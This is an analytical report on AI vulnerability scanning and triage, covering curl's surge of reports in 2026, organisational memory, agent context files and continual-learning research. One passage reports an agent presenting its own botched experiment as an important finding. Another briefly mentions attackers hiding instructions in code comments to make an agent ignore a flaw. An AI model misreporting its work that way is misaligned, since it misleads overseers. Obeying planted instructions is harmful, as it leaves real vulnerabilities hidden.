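The team received about ten reports a day in one stretch of October 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That was roughly twenty times the rate a year earlier, when it received three or four a week. Stenberg spent most of that October week answering, fixing and dismissing the reports.

The number of real vulnerabilities has also risen sharply. In late May the project estimated that it might publish 55 CVEs by the end of the year. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, reports that the project had already published 45 by September 18 and had at least 20 more waiting. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about as many as in the five years or so before September 2025.

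Stenberg's slides illustrate the cost of triage with an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them at half an hour each, which would cost about $128,000, some 400 times the price of the scan. The example assumes that people check every finding by hand. A good harness should make that unnecessary, but curl's maintainers do have to deal with whatever strangers send them.

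The maintainers first responded by accepting no vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, although they kept supporting paying customers. Stenberg describes an almost immediate sense of relief. The team reviewed neglected contributions, improved the documentation and took holidays. Because the project issues its own CVE numbers, it is supposed to answer reports of some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such emergency arose. Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long time, but that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

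The relief had ended by October, when Stenberg wrote that all the main maintainers felt overloaded and close to their limit. Since October 26 the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on GitHub, where anyone can read them, and has kept only high and critical ones private. In recent years the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions below high severity, so the change covers nearly all of them.

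Stenberg accepts that attackers will now learn of minor flaws somewhat earlier. In return, outsiders can help assess a report, write the fix and look for similar mistakes nearby. Researchers with AI tools already looked for such mistakes after every release by searching the new fixes for anything the team had overlooked, and the new policy lets them do this before the release.

The team had also considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but that wouldn't have worked because a reporter can appeal under the CVE programme's rules, and someone else would then issue the CVE. The nearest alternative was to raise the standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

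There are some signs that working in public helps. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, writes that the team received eight new reports in the week to November 21 and confirmed none of them as vulnerabilities, and that turning a public report into an ordinary bug takes almost no effort. Newcomers, many of them using AI, have been sending in fixes for the public bugs. By that week, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record for a single year.

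But a maintainer still has to review each contribution, so Stenberg now spends more of his time on other people's changes. AI-assisted changes vary in quality, and he suspects that some contributors don't understand the code their agents wrote. curl now limits each person to two open proposals.

OSS Scanner sent another 25 findings in the first week of December, all rated low. The team already had 19 CVEs to publish with the release on December 9, so it put the new batch aside until afterwards, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

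## What a team remembers about its code and a model must be told

Organisational memory is everything a team knows about its software and the reasons for its design, written down or not. It helped curl's maintainers tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs when they judged OSS Scanner's claims, because they know how applications use curl and which risks the project has already accepted. A model new to a project has only what it can read and what it retained from training, which is one of the main arguments for expecting experienced teams to stay ahead.

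### One missing check

Suppose a photo-sharing company runs a small program that deletes albums on request without checking who sent the request. An agent that reads the code will probably report that anyone can delete anyone else's photos.

The repository contains the code, the tests and the history of changes. The history can help prevent mistakes. If an old commit message records that a programmer added a length check after an attack, anyone who tidies up that code later has a reason to keep the check.

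Other knowledge is written down outside the repository, in tickets, design documents and reports on past incidents. At the photo company, a design document from 2021 explains that a gateway in front of the album service checks every user's identity. The engineers therefore left the check out of the service itself. An agent with this document would withdraw its report.

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. In 2023 an engineer gave a printing company a direct connection to the album service, bypassing the gateway, and never updated the document. She knows that anyone who broke into the printing company's computers could delete every album. The agent was right to report the missing check, but it would have dismissed this real flaw if it had relied on the document.

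Missing memory can therefore cause false alarms or missed flaws, and an outdated document can do more harm than none.

### Why the gap might last

Bajaj and colleagues describe a false alarm in which an agent reported an automated job on GitHub because it would expose the passwords for several critical applications. Only a developer who already had the organisation's GitHub credentials could start the job. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that models also rate flaws too highly when they can't see the other safeguards around the code, and that maintainers may already have accepted some of the risks.

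Czarniak (2026), who works at Google's security consultancy Mandiant, argues in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that people will remain necessary because source code rarely shows everything a business intends. Some companies connect their agents to internal wikis and issue trackers, but corporate documents are often stale, incomplete or contradictory. An agent might find an old diagram and confidently describe a protection that no longer exists.

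Testing doesn't always show whether a flaw is real either, because a program's behaviour doesn't show what its owners intended. When a test fails, the agent often can't tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the test was badly made. Czarniak also points out that a person reviewing a design may ask why a service has such broad access to a database. Mandiant sells that kind of review, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the problem he describes is real.

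The chief technology officer of Veracode, which sells tools for testing software security, argues in TechRadar's *AI models can't fully understand security* that models can't grasp risk. The headline adds "and they never will". He says even the largest models can't hold enough in memory to work out which data is dangerous and why. His main evidence is that models chose secure code only 55% of the time in Veracode's research.

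That figure measures how secure models' code is when nobody asks them to make it secure, not how well they find flaws. A programmer who writes careless code can still review other people's code well. A low score today also doesn't justify the word "never". Mozilla fixed hundreds of serious flaws that models had found, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't understand security, unless understanding means more than being able to find and demonstrate a flaw.

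Large programs don't fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. At ten tokens a line, Wireshark's 2.1 million lines would come to about 21 million tokens, while the models behind the security agent in *Code-Augur* (2026) have a window of one million. The agent is set to condense its text at 800,000 tokens, but it never reached that point, even on Wireshark. It divides the work among sub-agents and passes each one only the code it needs. Wireshark's developers presumably don't remember all of its code either.

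The sub-agents may not always have found the right code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) classified 5,896 false alarms, and a prominent cause was that the detector had failed to follow the code from one function to the next. Czarniak describes dangerous input that enters a program on line 10 and becomes safe on line 500, by which time the model may have lost track of it. The harder problem now is choosing what to read and connecting the pieces, which a larger context window alone won't solve.

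### What knowing a project was worth in 2025

Knowing a project saves people a lot of time. For its original time-horizon paper in March 2025, METR had contractors and its own maintainers resolve the same few issues in METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

A few months later METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial that many people cite as evidence that models lack this knowledge. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and the work took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved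 about 20%.

METR named the models' lack of unwritten context as one of five likely causes of the 19% slowdown. The others were the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output and too much optimism about AI. The trial couldn't separate these causes, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from missing context. It also covered ordinary programming, with little security work.

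METR's later results suggest instead that AI saves developers time. In February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial who took part again now took 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was only 4% less. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks for which they most wanted it out of the study.

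The returning developers presumably knew their projects at least as well as before, so the improvement most likely came from better tools and more practice with them. Unwritten knowledge may still have limited the gain, but it evidently didn't keep AI from becoming more useful than it was in 2025.

### Written instructions for coding agents

If missing knowledge holds agents back, writing it down for them should help. Over 60,000 open-source projects now include a file for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically contains an overview of the code, build and test commands, and the project's conventions.

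Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and ran each of four combinations of agent and model with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file. A patch succeeded if it passed all the tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. The generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and increased costs by 23%.

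The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But the overviews didn't speed up their search for the files they needed to change, probably because agents can already navigate a repository by searching it.

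Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Different ways of supplying context made no measurable difference to correctness, and he could rule out an effect larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed because they chose the wrong pattern, designed a feature badly or connected its parts incorrectly. A project's real instruction file never turned a near miss into a success.

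These experiments are limited evidence about organisational memory. The files in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests averaged only 641 words, and few teams would try to fit ten years of decisions into that. The researchers also had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, using the original fix as a guide. Every agent received this specification, with or without the file, and it included some of the information that a developer starting from a vague bug report would have to ask colleagues for. The tests therefore show that a short general guide adds little once someone has explained the task properly. Security work often lacks that explanation, because the person or model searching for flaws has to decide what would count as one.

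### More context for security searches

Galea Curmi and Wilde varied the context in a real search for vulnerabilities. They used a program that routes requests to language models, and nobody had published its flaws. Four models searched about 150 files under eight conditions, twice each, and a separate review confirmed or rejected the findings.

A minimal prompt simply asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a file. A detailed prompt added a list of types of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms. In other conditions the model also received information about the project. One version added a map of the code, which showed which functions call each other and where outside input enters. Another added the repository's documents and its configuration and deployment files, which is closer to what people usually mean by organisational memory. These are the average numbers of confirmed vulnerabilities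 per run:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map | Detailed prompt and project documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 17.5 |

The paper's headline comparison is between the minimal prompt and the detailed prompt with the code map. With the latter, the smallest model, Gemma, found 96% more flaws, GLM 38% more, Composer 20% more and GPT-5.5 no more. The weaker models gained most, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the prompt also changed. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, the map helped only Gemma. The project documents helped none of the four models.

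These results do not show that documents do harm. Composer and GLM may simply have done more work with the detailed prompt alone, since those runs cost roughly three to five times as much as the runs with added context. GPT-5.5 is the better test because its costs were nearly equal. It found 84.0 vulnerabilities with the documents and 86.5 without them, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. The share of its reports that failed review was also practically the same, at 6.6% with the documents and 6.5% without. This is disappointing, because knowledge of a project should help most with preventing false alarms.

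However, these documents all came from the repository, where an agent could have opened them anyway. Nobody gave the models tickets, incident reports or an engineer's explanation of which risks the company accepts. The detailed prompt, which contained general security advice and nothing about this project, helped all four models.

The code map did somewhat better on a different set of programs. Given 21 files with known flaws in C and C++ projects, each of the four models found one or two more with the map than without it, which raised their combined total from 43 to 49 out of 84. The models didn't have to decide where to look, because they were given only files known to be vulnerable. The same was true in HoF-Bench, where the short briefings had helped little.

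A project's past mistakes may be more useful than its general description. Bajaj and colleagues used agents to rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. They told the agents about past vulnerabilities in the C versions that were not memory errors, and instructed them not to repeat those. A second agent, given details of the past flaws, then searched the Rust versions and in a single pass found several repeated vulnerabilities per library on average.

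A list of old flaws didn't stop one agent from writing them again, but it seems to have helped another agent find flaws. Every run included the list, so the experiment can't show how much it affected either agent. The result fits the way people work, since a specific past mistake suggests where to look, unlike a general overview.

### When the agent has the information and still fails

An engineer's April 2026 blog post, *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked*, describes a small test on Jenkins, a two-million-line program that companies use to build and test their software. The engineer gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the code from just before each of 21 bug fixes. The model fixed 12 bugs with only the description from the bug tracker, and 13 when he also described the change and named the files involved. Claude Opus 4.7 also fixed 13 with only the bug description.

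One failure bears directly on security. Jenkins issues tokens that let other programs log in, and the agent's task was to let users choose when a token expires. The agent wrote the code for expiry dates but never changed the part of Jenkins that receives the user's request, so Jenkins would have silently ignored the chosen date. A token that a user expected to expire in a week could have kept working for much longer.

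In another task, the agent had to stop Jenkins from deleting a build that was still running. It added a check to the command that users type, but the correct fix put it in the function that performs every deletion, however it is requested. The agent that patched mruby made the same mistake.

The engineer concludes that models need design records and onboarding guides. He may be right, but he never tested whether supplying them helps. The repository contained the code that receives token requests and the function that deletes builds, and an agent could have followed the expiry date from the web page to where Jenkins stores it. The failures look like failures to trace a change through a large system, like those Khatri describes. Some of the rejected fixes may also have worked. One correct fix gave an existing function an extra input, and a test written for that design might reject a different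 solution.

curl had a similar problem with its first Mythos scan, in which three false alarms concerned behaviour that its documentation already described. Access to the right text is not enough if the model doesn't look for it or doesn't see why it matters.

### Epoch's test with a new employee's information

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, has tried to separate ability from missing information more directly, by giving models work that its own staff do. The tasks were unrelated to security but required the kind of judgement that triage does. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a chart, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt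 and no human help.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, some newer and some older, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. But when analysing a data centre, two Claude models matched the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

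Missing context explains at most part of the shortfall. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October task in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. That many blank answers should look suspicious even to someone who has never worked at Epoch. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts and still drew a cluttered one. In November the models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

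GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 presumably received the same background information in November, so the 17-point gap between them must come from the models or their harnesses. But Epoch compared the models with the standard for its employees, some of whom have had years to learn what their colleagues want. No new employee attempted the same tasks with the same information and only one try, and a new employee might well have fallen short too.

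### Who can use the memory

When a team's knowledge of its code matters, defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can give that knowledge to their models. A company can supply its design documents and incident reports, let the agent question its engineers, and correct its mistakes. An outsider with the same model has to guess at what the company knows. AISLE's record on curl suggests this helps, although in that case people supplied much of the knowledge from memory.

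The advantage is smaller for open-source software, where attackers can read the code, its history and most of the discussion. Giving an agent more text also creates a risk. Czarniak warns that an attacker could use a code comment or a third-party component to hide instructions telling the agent to ignore a vulnerability. A company that relies on written memory therefore has to control who can add to it.

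Agents can also find out some things that nobody told them. One of Bajaj and colleagues' agents was examining the software of a Bluetooth device when it found that the code set certain encryption keys to zero, and it reported a vulnerability. A researcher then asked it to check its claim on the device. The recorded traffic showed that the device didn't encrypt its connection and that its settings never activated the suspicious code, so the agent withdrew that report. At the photo company, an agent with permission to inspect the live network could have discovered the printing company's connection without speaking to the engineer. Many companies would hesitate to trust an agent with that much access, though that could change.

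Human teams also lose knowledge of their code. The engineer who set up the connection may leave, and then nobody knows about it. The Jenkins test's author had first run into trouble at his own company, in code that nobody had touched for nearly ten years, inside a system with thousands of past contributors. The faulty network code in EDK II had no designated maintainer. In such cases people have to work out the reasons for a design from the code, just as a model does. A comparison that assumes the human team remembers everything describes a small, stable team like curl's.

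curl would also be a good place to measure how much of a team's knowledge text can replace. The project's public archive of reports contains hundreds of decisions about what counts as a vulnerability. Someone could run the same scanner twice on the same version of curl, once with the archive and the security policy and once without, and mix the two sets of findings before the maintainers judge them. If the archive raised the share of claims that proved to be vulnerabilities from November's 11% to 40% or 50% without hiding real flaws, most of what the model lacked was information. If the share hardly moved, the maintainers' advantage would have to lie in how they use what they know, or in something they have never written down.

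## Whether a model that does not learn on the job falls behind

A scanner could get curl's past decisions from an archive, but the maintainers also learn from each new report they judge. A colleague who sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities, only five of which they confirmed, would probably choose more carefully next time. A language model normally ends a job with the same abilities it started with. Many people expect models to stay behind experienced teams because they lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities.

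### Why the weights stay fixed

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same from the model's release until its maker replaces it. Text supplied during a job can change the model's answers, but only for that session. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

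Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to do often. Companies also test models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers the model's hacking ability and its safeguards against misuse, and those results would soon be out of date if the weights kept changing.

Smaller updates are cheaper, but they can cause catastrophic forgetting, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the finding back to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. A tiny model with two weights, a and b, shows how it happens:

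severity = a × R + b × M

Suppose a model scores each flaw as aR + bM, where R is 1 if strangers can reach the flaw and M is 1 if the flaw corrupts memory. Otherwise they are 0. Earlier training has set a to 3 and b to 4, so a reachable memory error scores 7. The company then puts its picture-reading code in a sandbox, and engineers rate reachable memory errors there at only 3. If the model trains on those cases alone, both weights fall by the same amount, to 1 and 2. The model now scores the sandboxed cases correctly, but its score for a flaw that shows a private album to a stranger also drops, from 3 to 1, even though that flaw has nothing to do with memory.

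The usual remedies are to mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that mattered before, or train the updated model to match the old one's answers. None would fully solve this example, because two weights can't represent all the cases. Adding a third weight for flaws inside the sandbox, set to −4, would correct the new scores without changing the old ones.

### One program, two audits

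Suppose an agent audits the photo viewer in March. It spends two hours working out how to build and test the program, then finds the unchecked caption length in the thumbnail code. It also reports the printing code, but the developers explain that an earlier function shortens every caption before printing. Over the summer they rewrite that function, and it stops shortening captions. In September they order a second audit. An agent that starts afresh spends another two hours on the build and again reports the printing code, which is now unsafe.

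With a long context, the developers give the September agent the whole record of the March session. The record includes the build commands. It also shows that the developers' explanation depended on the earlier function, so the agent can check whether that function has changed. However, reprocessing the record throughout the new job costs money, and after several audits the records no longer fit in the context. The harness must then shorten them and may drop a sentence the agent needs.

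With stored notes, the March agent writes a short file for the September agent. If it writes only that the printing code is safe, the September agent saves two hours but misses a real flaw. It would be better to name the function that shortens captions and recommend checking it again. People can at least inspect such notes. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files that several agents can share, with a log of every change and a way to undo it.

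With periodic retraining, the model's maker releases a new version between the audits. The new model may find flaws that the old one missed in March. But it won't have the developers' comments about a private program unless somebody provides them, so it may repeat false alarms that the developers have already answered.

Updating a model's weights while it is in use means training the March model further on its own reports and the developers' verdicts on them. By September it might habitually check where a length comes from before reporting a flaw, which would help on any program. It might also have learned to skip this printing code, and nobody could fix that by deleting a line from a file.

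### Patel's argument and the replies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that companies struggle to get humanlike work out of models largely because models don't improve with practice. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at this work. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences within a session, but lost them when the session ended.

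Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which would never be good enough. He expected that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 a model could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

Playing the saxophone, a skill that mostly can't be put into words, is a poor comparison for much security work, because a maintainer can often explain in two sentences why a report is wrong. Patel thinks written summaries are less brittle in software engineering, because so much of it is text. But he has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. An agent could likewise remove a security check if its summary left out why the check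 was there.

Patel was partly answering two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Bricken had said on the podcast that companies should be able to automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stalled, because they could easily collect data on the tasks. On that view, a model has less need to learn on the job if its maker trains it beforehand. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, describes laboratories training models this way, with practice environments for web browsers and Excel. Patel saw this as a sign of weakness, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He predicted that laboratories would release early forms of continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

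Some prominent researchers hold views closer to Patel's. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own laboratory, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Willison reports that Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder who has since left, said agents could not yet do the work of an employee or intern and might need a decade. Behrouz and colleagues at Google share Patel's premise that models are largely static after deployment. Anthropic has since worked on stored notes as well as training.

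Two researchers outside the laboratories replied to Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, gave even odds of humanlike learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. He expects a crude version first, in which companies train models on recent work every week and eventually every day. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, argued that people mostly learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can do much the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree.

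Greenblatt also thought most tasks had a bigger obstacle than the lack of learning. In mid-2025, agents fell short of what a software engineer could do in three hours. Models have since solved security tasks that would take an expert a full day, so the lack of learning probably explains more of the remaining gap now.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from experience. Its six tasks were to fix bugs, answer questions about an unfamiliar database, track radio transmitters, forecast furniture sales, estimate patients' survival and play poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each task is a series of problems with a pattern that the agent has to discover. The database, for instance, stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, and part of what the agent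 has learned is no longer true.

Each agent works through the series with its earlier experience available, and also attempts every problem as though it were the first. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

On the database, a correct answer scores the fraction of 15 trial queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it:

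(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 44%

Across all six tasks, the best gain was 25.4%. The table also shows the points gained on the bug-fixing task, where the maximum score is 19:

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Gain on all six tasks | Points gained on bug fixing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 2.7 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 0.7 | $38.60 |
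| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 3.0 | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 0.7 | $18.40 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 1.5 | $49.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 0.9 | $31.50 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | −0.3 | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | −0.8 | $27.20 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −1.3 | $13.30 |
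| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 1.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 0.6 | $14.30 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −1.6 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Keeping the whole history did get the top score, but with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 did equally well at the same cost.

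The bug-fixing task is the closest to security work. Agents tried to fix nine old bugs in one Python project and then ten in another. A successful repair scored higher if it used fewer of the 40 permitted steps, and a failed one scored zero. Mem0's gain of 3.0 points corresponds to about six fewer steps per bug, if the number of successful repairs stayed the same. Four of the twelve combinations did worse with experience than without it.

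These gains are less certain than they look, because Asawa and colleagues measured each system's score without experience only once. GPT-5.4's score without experience was 8.1 in Mem0 and 10.0 in ACE. ACE finished with the higher total, 11.6 against 11.1, but Mem0's measured gain was almost twice as large because its starting score was lower.

### New lessons against old ones

An agent that adapts quickly may discard something it will need again, while one that holds on to old lessons may keep applying them after they stop being true. Researchers call quick adaptation plasticity and the retention of useful lessons stability. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability, measured on the first problem after each change in conditions, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on, and plasticity, measured on the problems that follow.

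Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable combination, but it adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and agents with the whole history generally adapted better. GPT-5.4 with the whole history showed almost no stability. The stability figures are based on few problems, though, because each series contains at most a handful of changes.

An agent that learns on the job can overreact to feedback, as one did when forecasting sales. After a round that scored 0.945 out of 1, it concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales for five years. The next round scored 0.936, and the agent decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year. An agent that overreacted like this to a maintainer's verdicts might rate every flaw as low severity after one rejected report, then rate every flaw as high severity after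 one turned out to be serious.

Results also depend on how closely the jobs are related. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared series of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones with ordinary series that don't guarantee such connections. In the connected series, some memory designs were clearly better than others at helping the agent learn new lessons. In the ordinary series and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A second audit of the same program resembles a connected series. A contractor's agent that moves between unrelated programs will probably benefit less from its notes, and may do better without some of them.

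*SEA-Eval* (2026) found the same trade-off in existing agents. The agent that learned most aggressively gained most from experience but was unstable when tasks changed. Claude Code learned less but was more reliable, and it was the only agent that kept improving on similar tasks when unrelated work came between them.

### Better notes

Newer models take better notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that Claude must decide what to save before it knows what it will need. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that Anthropic reran the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Sonnet 4.6 saved unchecked guesses, while Opus 5 saved rules it had verified, along with past answers and warnings about traps. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained markedly from their notes, so the June results probably understate what current models can do.

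Anthropic also had models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon out of date, and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better at games anyway, so the badges don't show how much the notes helped. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks.

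Good notes help an agent only if it sees them. In one test Lorica describes, a harness stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each attempt. The right rule was available on 154 occasions but was among the six loaded on only 40 of them.

In another case, Claude recorded a building's position wrongly and kept walking into the same trap. Anthropic helped Claude get past the trap with a process it calls dreaming, in which the model rereads its session logs between jobs and corrects its notes. Dreaming could also improve a bad note from the March audit, but the March logs wouldn't show that the developers had rewritten a function in July, so the agent would also have to check the current code.

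### Google's sleep framework

Google's researchers use "dreaming" to mean a process that changes a model's weights. Google Research announced their method in *The sleep framework* on October 27, 2026, and Behrouz and colleagues' paper gives the details. The model alternates between a waking phase, when it takes in new information, and a sleep phase, when it takes in little or none.

Some layers of the model change often and others rarely. Before a fast-changing layer overwrites what it holds, the framework activates extra weights in a slower layer. It then trains only those extra weights, to make the updated model reproduce the answers it gave before the update. The slower layer's older weights stay frozen, much like a and b in the severity example after someone adds a third weight.

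In the dreaming phase, the model writes practice material about what it has just learned. A separate copy of the model trains on each piece, and the model earns a reward for that piece if the copy improves. Over time, the model learns to write more useful material.

In one experiment, a model trained on 200 passages and then answered questions about them without seeing the text. It got 31.9% right before training and 32.0% after ordinary training. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material, reached 43.2%, and the full sleep method reached 46.2%. Without dreaming, the sleep method reached 36.2%, so most of its gain came from dreaming.

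The framework also reduced forgetting. When models studied two unfamiliar languages one after the other, those that relied on context alone lost most of what they had gained. The version with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as when it studied each language separately. The other improvements were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 73.8% to 79.2%. On eight visual puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 80%, compared with SEAL's 72.5%, but with so few puzzles the difference could easily be chance.

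The models the paper names for these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and none of them worked as an agent over months. A score of 46.2% is too low for audits, because a maintainer who has ruled on a report needs the agent to remember the ruling every time. An agent that can look up the ruling in a file will be far more reliable than one that answers fewer than half the questions about what it studied. Weight updates look more promising for general skills. Lorica reports that after a 9-billion-parameter model was trained during use with help from a stronger model, its score on puzzles it hadn't seen rose from about 18% to 62%, though part of the gain came from learning to use the harness.

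### Which security work needs experience

Neither Continual Learning Bench nor AgentCL includes a security audit. Published figures on whether a security agent does better with notes from earlier audits than without them are hard to find. The bug-fixing task is only a rough substitute, because it doesn't count false alarms or test severity ratings.

Finding a flaw often takes little previous experience with the code. Mozilla's agents found hundreds of vulnerabilities by examining one file at a time with a very simple instruction. Lacking that experience can even help, because an agent with no record of why someone dismissed a suspicion will check it again, as in the September audit.

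Notes might still help when an agent searches the same code repeatedly. In HoF-Bench, repeated passes by one model kept finding many of the same vulnerabilities. Notes on what earlier passes had examined could direct the next pass to other parts of the code. But notes wouldn't help much if the model missed the other flaws because they were too hard for it.

Judging severity depends more on experience. After seeing a few dozen decisions, a newcomer to curl's team would learn that the maintainers seldom worry about option combinations that no real application uses. Written rules with examples could teach a model much of this, though the model would also need to notice when the team's standard changes, as curl's did during the autumn. OSS Scanner's December batch could give an early indication if Anthropic gave the scanner the team's verdicts on the November claims.

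Some repeated mistakes are easier to prevent with a note than others. Many agents' patches for Wireshark relied on a length that an attacker controls, and a one-line note naming the right function might prevent that. The agent that patched mruby added a check where the program crashed and left the cause in place. Even with a note to fix the cause, the agent would still have to find it, so training is more likely to help than a note.

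A model that does not learn on the job is at a small disadvantage when searching code for security flaws and a larger one when triaging them. Notes can supply many of the lessons it needs for triage, but they are less effective at helping it judge when an old lesson no longer applies.

### A new model every two months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, followed by versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and, on September 22, 5.5, about one new version every two months. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Opus 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its system card. Few engineers improve that much in seven months, and a new model brings its improvement to every program at once.

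The bug-fixing task allows a rough comparison between a better model and more experience. Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.1 without experience and 9.8 with its whole history. Opus 4.7 scored 8.9 without experience, so switching to the stronger model raised the score about two-thirds as much as letting Sonnet keep its history. Opus with its history scored 10.4. The scores without experience come from single measurements. Opus also belongs to a more expensive line of models, so the gain from switching isn't purely the effect of a newer release.

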